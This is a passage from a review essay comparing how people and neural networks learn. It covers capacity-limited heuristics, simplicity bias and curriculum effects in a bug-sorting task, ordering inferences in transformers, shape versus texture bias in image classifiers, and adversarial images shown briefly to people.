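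Response times give some independent evidence that the fitted penalty on storing a strategy measures something real. In all three main experiments, students fitted with a higher penalty also answered faster (in the first, the rank correlation between penalty and response time was −0.42). But this evidence is indirect, because response time reflects how long a strategy takes to run, while the penalty applies to storing it. Students who cared less about the task might also have answered quickly and used simpler rules.

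A more direct test is to reduce people's capacity and see whether they simplify. Binz and colleagues cite an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer (2003) in which people had to recall the cues from memory. With a demanding second task, 72 percent appeared to decide by the best cue that distinguished the options, compared with 56 percent without the second task. Other studies found that older people and people under emotional stress used simpler strategies. These results support the general idea that limited capacity encourages heuristics, but they don't show that description length is the right limit.

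One argument for description length is that it produces both one-reason decisions and equal weighting. Theories in which each step of a computation carries a penalty easily explain one-reason decisions but have trouble with equal weighting. Theories in which heuristics come from strong prior beliefs have the opposite problem.

However, a price on bits is hard to distinguish from a lack of experience. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, used the same kind of price in a gambling task, where a player has ten turns to choose between two slot machines with unknown average payoffs. They show that training on N examples with a price of β is equivalent to statistical learning with an assumed

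N̂ = N / β

examples. Doubling the price therefore has the same effect as assuming half as much experience. Someone whose choices match a high price may have little storage to spare, or may just be new to this kind of problem.

In the gambling task, the networks with the highest penalties on complexity mostly chose the machine with the better estimated payoff and ignored how uncertain the estimates were. Networks with lower penalties earned more. Binz and Endres compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 rounds. For 42 of them, the family of networks explained the choices much better than the rule of always taking the machine that looks better. The best-matching value of N̂ was 1,024 or below for 18 people and 4,096 or above for 26. Nobody was best matched by the value in between, 2,048, and the researchers cannot explain this gap, which is a reason to be careful about treating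 N̂ as a measure of a person's capacity.

### Would other tasks lead to the same rule?

In Binz and colleagues' simulations, networks with the same capacity constraint learned one-reason decisions, equal weighting or neither, depending on their training tasks. Capacity alone therefore doesn't determine which rule a network learns, and any explanation of a human heuristic also needs a reasonable account of the tasks people learned from.

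ERMI is a partial check on this, because its tasks came from a different source and its strategies still differed between the three conditions in the same direction. But the researchers had requested those differences by telling the language model to list cues in order of importance for one set of tasks and to make higher values better for another. The prompt for tasks on learning how quantities are related began by saying that a psychologist wanted to run an experiment, so the language model may have drawn on what it had learned about psychology experiments as well as about the world. Jagadish and colleagues did compare the generated tasks with real datasets and found similar statistics. They also note that people's limits may already have shaped the text the language model learned from, in which case a model without any explicit limit could inherit some of them.

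The question is even more open for base-rate neglect. The explanation requires that base rates have seldom been useful to people who neglect them, and that people who are conservative, meaning they give new evidence too little weight, have seldom had useful evidence. To test this, researchers would have to record how informative base rates and evidence are in the situations people meet, or train people on questions where one is more useful than the other and see whether their bias changes.

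The students in Marburg read a sentence about the order or direction of the cues and used a suitable rule from the start, without getting better over the 30 rounds. The bounded networks could not do this. Binz and colleagues had trained a separate network for each condition. They suggest that people acquired their strategies before the experiment, through evolution or experience, and that a single network could learn to select among them if it received information about the environment. Until someone builds such a network, the model does more to explain why each rule suits its environment than how a person chooses between the rules.

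This division between slow and fast learning is also their answer to an objection from Gigerenzer and Todd, who argued that working out the best strategy under a limit can take more effort than solving the original problem. The bounded network does all of that work during training, and afterwards it only has to run. The answer works for people if they, too, had enough earlier practice on similar problems. In their review, Binz and colleagues propose training networks on collections of real decisions, such as a set of 20 that researchers assembled in the 1990s to compare heuristics with standard statistics. Researchers would then not have to invent the tasks, although someone would still have to choose which decisions to include.

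## Learning the simple rule before its exceptions

Binz and colleagues' networks learned simple rules because every bit they stored added to their loss. A network with plenty of capacity may also start with a simple rule, because gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, tends to pick up the dominant simple pattern in the data first and finer distinctions later. Researchers call this simplicity bias. People often learn in a similar way. A student of English who has learned to form the past tense with "-ed" may say "goed" until they learn the exception.

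### One rule and two exceptions

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared people and networks on a small task of this kind. Participants sorted drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each, which makes eight bugs. The researchers varied the details from person to person, but one version might look like this:

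| Body and antennae | Round wings | Double wings |
|---|---|---|
| hearts, long antennae | good | bad |
| hearts, short antennae | good | bad |
| stripes, long antennae | good | bad |
| stripes, short antennae | **bad** | **good** |

Looking only at the wings is a heuristic that gets six of the eight bugs right and the two exceptions wrong every time. The other two features are useless on their own, since half of the striped bugs are good and so are half of those with short antennae. A learner has to combine all three features to get every bug right.

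### Why the dominant pattern comes first

The mathematics is clearest in a simplified, linear network with two layers. Each pattern linking inputs to answers has a strength s, which is larger when the pattern explains more of the variation in the answers. If the network's weights start small, the weights for each pattern at first grow in proportion to eˢᵗ, where t is the training time. Growth speeds up because the two layers multiply each other, so larger weights in one layer make the other change faster.

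Suppose two patterns have strengths of 2 and 1, and the weights for both start at 0.01. When the weights for the stronger pattern have grown a hundredfold, to 1, those for the weaker one have grown only tenfold, to 0.1. At that point, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the stronger pattern.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to several other types of network. They call a solution simple if a network with few units could compute it. The loss stays almost level for a while, drops quickly as the network moves to a solution that needs more units, and then levels off again. Networks with different starting weights can improve smoothly instead.

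The training method matters too. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns strong and weak patterns at the same time. They added a bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position revealed the answer. Networks trained by gradient descent relied on the digit alone for longer, while those trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to become the dominant pattern, gradient descent did worse than Muon. But Muon does not always remove the bias toward learning the dominant pattern first. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found that training on small batches of examples makes Muon learn patterns one at a time again.

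Simplicity bias favours a shortcut feature when that feature is the dominant pattern. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to classify coloured digits as low or high, and the networks learned the colour first and the digit later. Some networks never learn to use more than the easy cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), several features each predicted the answer perfectly, but the networks used only the simplest.

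Learners may start with something even simpler than a rule. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which the first answers of both people and networks reflected how common each label was, whatever the input. Knowing how common each label is doesn't help with the bugs, because half of them are good.

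### Three orders of training

In the first bug experiment, 207 people saw five blocks of 48 bugs and learned after each answer whether it was right. They then classified every bug twice without feedback. A curriculum is a planned order of training examples, and Rubruck and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- *Simple to complex:* the share of exceptions rose in even steps from none in the first block to half in the last.
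- *Complex to simple:* the same blocks came in reverse order.
- *No curriculum:* a quarter of the bugs in every block were exceptions.

Each participant was scheduled to see 60 exceptions in 240 trials. For each participant, the researchers trained a network with 32 hidden units on the same bugs in the same order, adjusting its weights after each one. They also added random noise to the hidden units' activity.

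They compared each block of answers with nine fixed strategies, allowing for occasional slips. These strategies included following the wing rule, following it but reversing the exceptions, going by the wrong feature, and always giving the same answer. If no strategy fitted clearly better than random answers, they classified the block as random. The table gives the shares at the final test.

| Order of training | Rule and exceptions: people | Rule and exceptions: networks | Rule only: people | Rule only: networks |
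|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| No curriculum | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Complex to simple | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

Without a curriculum, people and networks both tended to learn the rule first. In the third block, 48 percent of people followed the rule alone and 25 percent had added the exceptions. People got only 44 percent of the exceptions right in the first block, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many were applying the rule to them. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44 percent, at around the 70th trial. The networks typically passed 60 percent accuracy on the other bugs after 48 trials, but took 144 on the exceptions.

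In the test, the simple-to-complex order helped people with both the exceptions and the other bugs. It made the networks about 7 percentage points better on exceptions but 2 points worse on the rest. This loss came from the last block, where half of the bugs were exceptions. When the researchers gave every network an extra block in which the usual quarter of the bugs were exceptions, the loss disappeared, as did the harm from the complex-to-simple order. The benefit for exceptions shrank by about a third.

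No participants received such an extra block, so some of the differences between the groups of people may also come from what they had just seen, especially in the complex-to-simple group, whose last block contained no exceptions.

Other experiments support a benefit from delaying exceptions, within limits. Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021), in *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, taught people which flowers prefer sun and which prefer shade. At the final test, people who had seen exceptions from the start did no better than chance on them, while people who first saw them in the second block did better than chance. But the improvement came from only one of the two exceptions. Song, Printzlau and colleagues (2026), in *Category learning in adults but not children benefits from delayed introduction*, found the benefit in adults but not in a group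 of children aged 7 to 9, although the older children in that group did benefit.

### Unlearning a rule

Rubruck and colleagues think introducing exceptions gradually works because it helps learners undo an overly simple solution. Early in training, a network's hidden layer separates the bugs almost entirely by their wings. The other features barely affect the hidden units, so they produce only weak gradients and the network is slow to start using them.

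The researchers measured this with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is how much the hidden layer's responses to the eight bugs vary along direction i. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3 if it is spread equally over three. After training, the ratio averaged 2.37 with the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 with no curriculum. The difference is small, but across all the networks the ratio had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on exceptions.

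If the explanation is right, the curriculum should help more when learners have more to undo. To test this, the researchers had 1,027 new participants first sort bugs of another colour. One group could sort them by a single feature, while the other had to use a combination of two. For example, bugs might be good if they had round wings and hearts or double wings and stripes, and bad otherwise. Networks trained on the same sequences had a participation ratio of 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the two-feature task. People and networks then learned the rule with exceptions, either in the simple-to-complex order or with no curriculum.

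The curriculum improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature task and 1.8 points after the two-feature task. In people, it raised the share who had mastered the exceptions by the last block from 42 to 79 percent after the one-feature task, and from 51 to 73 percent after the two-feature task. When the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer, the curriculum still helped, but the earlier task no longer made a difference.

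The evidence that people's representations become compressed is indirect. During the one-feature task, some people slowed down mainly when the relevant feature changed from one bug to the next, which suggests that they were attending to that feature and ignoring the others. These people later benefited more from the curriculum.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones. The wing rule was both simple and frequent, since it used one feature and applied to three quarters of the bugs. The preparatory tasks are a better test because neither had exceptions. The one-feature task was easier for both people and networks, so simplicity seems to matter as well as frequency.

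### Fitted curves and a real prediction

Some of the resemblance between people and networks in the first experiment comes from fitting. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise, and kept the one whose accuracy came closest to people's over all three orders of training. They also fitted a lapse rate, the share of answers given at random, which came out at 0.30. If a network's own probability of being right was p, they recorded it as 0.7p + 0.15, so a perfect network would have scored 85 percent. After this fitting, the typical gap between the networks' accuracy curves and people's was still about 8 percentage points.

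The fit is therefore weak evidence that people and networks learn at the same speed or reach the same accuracy. The evidence that the simple-to-complex order helps depends less on the fit, because that order improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations. But the researchers had also chosen small starting weights and added noise partly because theory predicts simplicity bias and curriculum effects under those conditions, so a network set up differently might not have learned like people.

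The second experiment was a stronger test because the researchers kept all the settings from the first and fitted only two new lapse rates, which affect the recorded answers but not the learning. The networks showed a larger benefit after the one-feature task without having been fitted to it, and people also showed a larger benefit after that task.

The bug task is one of six classic sorting problems that use the same kind of eight stimuli, and a network that succeeds on one may not match people on the others. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) compared people with two meta-learned networks on all six. One network was trained without realistic tasks, and its learning curves did not match people's. The other, ERMI, was trained on tasks generated by a language model and came closer.

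### Putting seven things in order

Prior knowledge can also affect how a learner reasons about something new. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught 40 people which of two objects some aliens preferred. The seven objects had a fixed order, but people practised only on pairs of neighbours. The test included pairs further apart.

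One way to answer is to learn a rank for each object and compare the ranks. Objects far apart are then easier to tell apart. If the comparison is subject to normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of a correct answer for objects d places apart is

P(correct) = Φ(d / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, this gives 63 percent for neighbours and 98 percent for objects six places apart. Another way is to reason step by step, from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C". Distant pairs are then harder, because they usually take more steps.

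People's answers fitted one method or the other, depending on the test. With the familiar objects and no clues on the screen, accuracy rose with distance. With new objects and clues about neighbouring pairs, accuracy fell with distance and answers took longer. Ten small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, showed the same two patterns in accuracy.

Russin and colleagues predicted the direction of both effects instead of fitting the networks to people's answers. But they trained the networks on worked examples of the step-by-step method, so the networks did not develop it without such examples. The fall in accuracy also depended on how many steps the researchers allowed, since distant pairs needed more steps. The match on familiar objects is more informative, because training on the fixed order used only neighbouring pairs and their correct answers.

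Language models can be tested without special training. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for familiar facts, such as countries' populations, but fell with distance for made-up facts about people's heights. However, these models learned from text written by people, which contains many examples of step-by-step reasoning.

Familiar knowledge can also interfere with reasoning from new information. In a second experiment, 99 people read statements about which animals were heavier and had to answer according to the statements. Accuracy rose with distance when the statements matched the animals' real weights, but fell with distance and was lower overall when the order was shuffled. When clues reversed an order that transformers had learned particularly well, the transformers mostly kept to the learned order if they had to answer immediately. With more reasoning steps, they increasingly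 followed the clues.

How often each order appeared in training influenced which method the transformers learned. The researchers trained them on 100 different orders of the same items. When a few orders dominated, the networks became good at remembering those orders but poor at working out new ones. When all the orders were equally common, the networks became good at working out new orders but poor at remembering the ones they had seen. Between these extremes, they could do both. People also meet some orders that stay the same and others that change, since a horse is always heavier than a dog but the tallest child differs from class to class. Russin and colleagues tested the effect of this mixture only in networks, because varying it throughout a person's childhood would be hard.

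## Recognizing objects: cues that networks use and people ignore

In the bug task, people and networks both started with the wings. Photographs contain many more cues. A photograph of a cat shows its outline, coat and colour, and usually a background such as a sofa or a garden. Researchers alter the picture to find out which of these cues a network or a person relies on. These tests have shown some of the clearest differences between networks and people.

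### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. Researchers call this a cue-conflict test.

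Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, because some of the pictures were hard to recognize. The usual measure, called shape bias, leaves those answers out:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

In the repainted pictures, people almost always went by shape, while all four networks went by texture more often than not. The networks had correctly classified every object and every texture when each appeared in a separate picture, so a simple inability to recognize the objects does not explain their choices. People had also done better than the networks with black silhouettes and line drawings, but networks often do badly on any picture that looks very different from their training photographs, whichever cue is missing.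 Repainted pictures are a fairer test because they look more like photographs.

The texture bias may come from ImageNet itself. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only analyse patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a cat. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet pictures. A network trained on these photographs therefore has little need to learn outlines.

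To change the training environment, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the small-patch network's score fell to 10 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent, up from 22. It also performed better than the original network on almost every kind of distortion tested, apart from blurring, though it had not trained on any of them.

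Texture was a shortcut feature for the original ResNet-50. Relying on it worked well on ordinary photographs, where the network's five best guesses included the right label 93 percent of the time. On repainted photographs, they included it 16 percent of the time, although the network could still have used the outlines. As in the hearing experiments, a different training environment made the same kind of network behave more like people.

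### Problems with the pictures

Researchers still use the cue-conflict test widely, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that its results are unreliable, partly because many of the pictures don't show both cues clearly. A keyboard repainted with elephant skin, for example, is unrecognizable as a keyboard. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the shapes and textures, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This casts some doubt on the human score as well, since people can't choose a texture they don't recognize.

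The formula for shape bias also doesn't measure how well a network recognizes anything. A network that identifies 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures scores 80 percent, as does one that identifies 80 percent of the shapes and 20 percent of the textures. The test also considers only a few of the labels a network can give. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test may count the answer as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all the labels, networks trained on ImageNet identified only 4 percent of the shapes and 21 percent of the textures.

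Their replacement uses 6,000 pictures from 20 categories. Ten categories have a characteristic shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a characteristic texture, such as strawberries. The pictures show each cue in as pure a form as possible, and people agreed much better about them (0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures). The new score takes into account how close a network came to the right label:

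sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of pictures and rᵢ is the rank the network gives the right label for picture i. If the right label ranks first for one picture and fourth for another, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63. A network's preference for shape is its sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of its sensitivities to shape and texture.

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 has almost no preference. Its texture score is 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the old test. Kim and colleagues note that in 2025 Burgert and colleagues weakened the cues in pictures and also concluded that this network does not depend strongly on texture.

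Newer networks lean towards shape. Kim and colleagues tested versions of OpenCLIP, which learned from about two billion pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from 142 million pictures without labels. All of them showed a statistically significant preference for shape on the new test. On the old test, all the DINOv2 versions did, but only one of the three OpenCLIP versions. The strong texture bias found in 2018 may therefore be due partly to the test pictures and partly to the older networks.

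However, a test that presents each cue alone mostly measures which cues a network can use, and reveals less about which it would rely on when an object has both shape and surface cues. People, too, can recognize a strawberry by its surface, but they may still go by shape when they learn about a new object.

### New objects with a better cue than shape

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) studied that choice by teaching people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects. Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five straight segments. The layout of the segments gave the object its shape, and each of the five categories had its own shape.

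The objects had a second cue to their category. In one experiment, it was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place. In the others, it was the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. The other details varied at random, so a learner could not succeed by memorizing an accidental feature.

Each group of 25 people learned one set of objects. They saw each picture for one second, chose a category and found out the right answer. After every 60 pictures, they took a test without feedback. Some test pictures kept the shape without the second cue, while others kept the second cue but scattered the segments so that there was no shape to recognize. A third kind combined the shape of one category with the second cue of another. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

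The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the new objects. Two other well-known networks gave the same pattern of results. Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what an ideal statistical learner would do if it started with no preference for any cue.

#### When both cues were perfect

In the first version, shape and the second cue each predicted the category every time, so an ideal learner would use both. People scored between 70 and 89 percent on new objects with both cues. But when the second cue was a patch, the colour of a segment or the size of the patches, they scored only 20 to 24 percent on pictures without a shape, which means they had learned nothing measurable about that cue.

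The network did the opposite, scoring well on pictures that had only the second cue and worse on those that had only the shape. When the two cues conflicted, it mostly followed the second. It still learned something about shape in three of the four experiments.

The colour of the whole object was an exception for people. Of the 25 participants, 13 relied on it and the other 12 relied on shape, but hardly anyone used both.

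#### When shape was the weaker cue

In the second version, a fifth of the training pictures had scattered segments and therefore no shape. The second cue was present in every training picture, so someone who used it could get them all right. Someone who went only by shape could expect to get at most 84 percent right: all of the 80 percent that had a shape, and a fifth of the rest by guessing.

The network adapted and relied almost entirely on the second cue. In most of the experiments, its accuracy was close to chance on pictures that had only the shape. When the second cue was patches, segment colours or patch sizes, people kept relying on shape and scored between 18 and 24 percent on pictures with only the second cue. When the second cue was the colour of the whole object, 18 of 25 people relied on it, up from 13, so people may adapt to some extent if the better cue is simple.

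Malhotra and colleagues considered whether the patches were too small to see. In a pilot study, they highlighted a patch in one picture and asked people to click on the same position in the next. The typical click was off by a quarter of a patch's width. The results were also similar whether people saw each picture for three seconds or a tenth of a second.

#### When there was no shape at all

People may have overlooked the second cue because shape drew their attention. To test this, Malhotra and colleagues trained new groups of ten people on pictures with scattered segments, where the second cue was the only one available.

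| Cue | People, when the cue was better than shape | People, when there was no shape | Network, when there was no shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | at chance | 17% (at chance) | high |
| Colour of one segment | at chance | 21% (at chance) | high |
| Average patch size | at chance | 52% | high |
| Colour of the whole object | 18 of 25 people relied on it | 99% | high |

People could partly learn to use patch size when they couldn't rely on shape, so shape may have kept them from learning it when both were available. But they could not learn the first two cues even when no other cue competed with them.

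In a final experiment, the researchers told people which kind of cue to look for and showed them two examples with the cue highlighted. They also tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered more money for correct answers. The groups that had to use a patch or the colour of a segment still did no better than chance. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The network, however, had learned the same cues with almost no errors.

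### A bias from the environment or from the learner?

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network can acquire a shape bias from its training pictures. People might acquire theirs in the same way. Researchers can test this with the new objects, because a bias that depends only on the current environment should change when the environment does.

For comparison, someone who moves from London to Paris has learned to look right before crossing the road, because the nearest cars in London come from that side. If they adjust within a day, the traffic around them determines where they look. If they still look right a month later, something in them must be preserving the habit, even though they learned it from traffic.

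To test a network that, like people, already favoured shape, Malhotra and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures and then trained it on the new objects. It used shape more than the ordinary ResNet-50 had, but switched to the second cue when that cue was more reliable. It did so even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers, so that it could learn only how to combine the features it already had. The network kept its shape bias only as long as its training supported it, so it had the same kind of bias as people but for a different reason.

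The experiment does not show that people are born with a shape bias. Malhotra and colleagues cite studies in which intensively teaching very young children new categories gave them this bias. The network does not explain why people keep relying on shape when another cue works better.

#### Too many colours to remember

People may miss a colour cue because they can hold only a few colours in mind at once. Suppose one segment colour marks each category. The first object in a category might have red, blue, green, yellow and brown segments, and the next one red, purple, orange, grey and pink. To notice that only red appears in both, a person has to remember five colours from one example to the next, with objects from other categories in between. For all five categories, that could mean keeping track of 25 colours. A network, by contrast, can store what it learns in millions of weights. Malhotra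 and colleagues point out that such networks can even learn arbitrary labels for a million pictures of random static.

On this account, relying on shape is a heuristic that suits a learner with a small memory. The account also fits the last experiment, since knowing that segment colour matters doesn't make the colours easier to remember. But the researchers inferred the memory limit from people's failures and didn't build it into a network. Binz and colleagues limited capacity in their experiments on judgment, and a similar test would be possible here. If a network that could carry only a few colours from one picture to the next started to rely on shape, the explanation would be much stronger.

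People also had less practice than the network, seeing 300 pictures in the main experiments while the network went through 2,000 repeatedly until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to patch size with much more training. But practice is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the network favoured the second cue from the start of training and people showed no sign of moving towards it.

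#### Why colour is easier for a network

In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) used even simpler pictures to investigate why networks so readily pick up colour and texture. In one set, horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones were green or magenta, so a network could sort them by shape or by colour.

Four standard networks learned to sort the training pictures perfectly. They performed at chance on grey rectangles, and when Jarvers and Neumann swapped the colours, nearly all the networks' answers followed the colour. The researchers then trained networks on grey shapes alone. Some designs could not learn the task, but small convolutional networks learned it almost perfectly. The same kind of network had largely ignored shape when colour was available, so an inability to use shape can't fully explain the reliance on colour.

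Their explanation starts from what happens to one picture when a network learns from another. If the network's output for a picture x is f(x), a small training step on picture x′ changes that output by about

−η × K(x, x′) × ∂L/∂f(x′)

As before, η is the step size and L is the loss. K(x, x′) measures how much the outputs for the two pictures depend on the same weights in the same way. If K(x, x′) is large, correcting the network's answer to one picture also changes its answer to the other.

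In networks that had come to rely on colour or texture, pairs of pictures with a large K usually belonged to the same category. A training step that improved the answer for one red rectangle would also improve it for other red rectangles, so many small steps added up. In networks that relied on shape, the groups of pictures that influenced one another did not match the categories in this way. Jarvers and Neumann think these shared improvements dominate training before shape has much effect. When they weakened the match between groups and categories, networks learned to use shape, which supports their explanation.

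One small network used shape to some extent even when colour was available. Its neighbouring locations competed, so activity faded inside uniform areas and stood out at distinctive places. After training on coloured rectangles, it classified 87 percent of the grey ones correctly. Jarvers and Neumann took the competition between locations from biology, so the result suggests that the structure of the visual system could contribute to people's shape bias, alongside memory limits and experience.

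#### Pictures in the order a child sees them

Ordinary training also leaves out the way infant vision develops, which could matter. A newborn sees a blurred, low-contrast world, and its vision sharpens over the following months and years. Blur removes fine texture before it removes large outlines, so a network trained first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones might learn outlines first, just as the order of training affected what people and networks learned about the bugs.

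Researchers call such a schedule a developmental visual diet. A higher shape bias on the cue-conflict test would not show that the schedule explains human vision, because training on repainted pictures can also raise shape bias. A stronger test would be to then train the network on Malhotra and colleagues' objects and see whether it still relied on shape when another cue worked better.

### Parts of an outline and the whole

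A network may use local features of shape, such as the curve of an ear, without using the overall shape, such as the arrangement of ears, back and tail that makes up a cat. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested these separately in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, people's accuracy fell to 28 percent, while networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered small details of the contour instead, the networks failed but people had no difficulty.

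According to Jarvers and Neumann, networks trained on repainted pictures still seem unable to process the overall shape of an object, despite their high shape bias. The cue-conflict test can't detect this failure, because a network can classify an image as a cat from the edge of an ear alone.

#### Silhouettes

In a larger study, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes how they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third group showed many small copies of the object filling the picture, which kept its internal details but removed the usual outline.

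Networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, but that is a demanding standard, and the silhouette result is more informative because it held for so many kinds of network. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, since silhouettes are unlike most training photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues had warned about their own silhouettes. Networks can also match people's accuracy while making different mistakes. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, by Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), people's confusions between categories were weak and widely spread, while networks had fewer but stronger ones.

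#### Squares, spirals and stick figures

Networks do much better with some geometric shapes. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compared networks with people on three tasks. They also included a symbolic model, which describes a shape by explicit properties or by a short program for drawing it.

The first task used 11 four-sided figures, from a square to an irregular quadrilateral. People looked for the odd one out, and the researchers treated two figures as similar if people found them hard to tell apart. For the networks, they measured how much the internal responses to two figures differed. The best networks' similarities correlated with people's at about 0.9, compared with 0.68 for the symbolic model. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection did worse than the symbolic model.

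In the second task, people looked at one of 68 more varied shapes, then had to find it among six after a short delay. The researchers used networks to measure how similar the wrong choices were to the right one, and predicted from this how long people would take. For the best network, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.54. It rose to 0.71 when they added the length of the shortest program that could draw the shape, so this symbolic description captured something the network did not. The best possible correlation, given how much people's answers varied, was about 0.90.

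The third task used minimal drawings, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. For each photograph, the researchers ranked drawings of 24 things by how closely a network's response to each drawing matched its response to the photograph. They did the same with detailed line drawings. The right drawing's average position was 2.2 for the best network, compared with 12.5 for random ranking. Pajot and colleagues assume that people are perfect at this because the drawings are instantly recognizable.

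The amount of training data best predicted how closely networks matched people in the first two tasks, and the number of weights made little or no difference. In the third task, the training method mattered more, and networks that had learned to name objects did worst. The effect of the amount of data can't be fully separated from other causes, because large collections also tend to contain more varied pictures and researchers use different methods to train on them. The comparison also favours the networks somewhat, because the researchers chose the layer of each network that matched people best.

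Together with Kim and colleagues' results, this makes it unlikely that networks are generally insensitive to shape. Training on large and varied collections of pictures can bring their responses to simple figures close to people's. But a network can represent a square much as people do and still have trouble naming an animal from its silhouette.

### Pictures that mislead people at a glance

Adversarial images once seemed the most extreme case of networks using cues that people ignore. To make one, a researcher changes a picture slightly, in a pattern calculated to make a network misclassify it. The network may then label a panda as a gibbon, although people see no change in the picture. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such patterns affect people who have very little time to look.

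They started with a photograph X, such as one of a cat, and searched for an altered version X′ that networks would classify as a dog. The search minimized

−log P(dog | X′)

while changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. In the main test, ε was 32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which is visible on a screen but usually too small to change what a person with enough time would call the object.

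A pattern made for a single network may exploit a peculiarity of that network, so the researchers looked for changes that misled ten networks at once. They also blurred the outer part of each picture before it reached the networks, because people see less sharply away from the point they are looking at and the search should not use details they could not see.

The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns. They then had to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. They were less accurate with altered pictures than with the originals. To test whether the alterations just made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also took the pattern used to alter each picture and turned it upside down before adding it. This changed the picture by the same amount but hardly ever misled the networks. Participants made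 more mistakes with the original patterns than with the upside-down ones, though the difference was less clear for spiders and snakes than for pets and vegetables.

In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to a network, with "cat" and "dog" as the options. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the answer favoured by the alteration more than half the time. A loss of picture quality can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

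With unlimited time, people generally recognized the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that further processing in the brain may correct the first impression. Signals in the visual system travel backwards and sideways as well as forwards, and a brief glimpse leaves little time for the backward and sideways signals. The networks in the experiment passed signals only forwards. If they are right, people at first use some of the same cues as networks, then override them. But people with more time might still be vulnerable to other patterns that these networks cannot help researchers find.

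The evidence about longer viewing is also weaker than the evidence about short glimpses. It comes mostly from looking at the pictures and from a survey of 13 participants. A follow-up by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle changes can influence people too, so a careful look may not make people immune.

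#### Guessing what a machine sees

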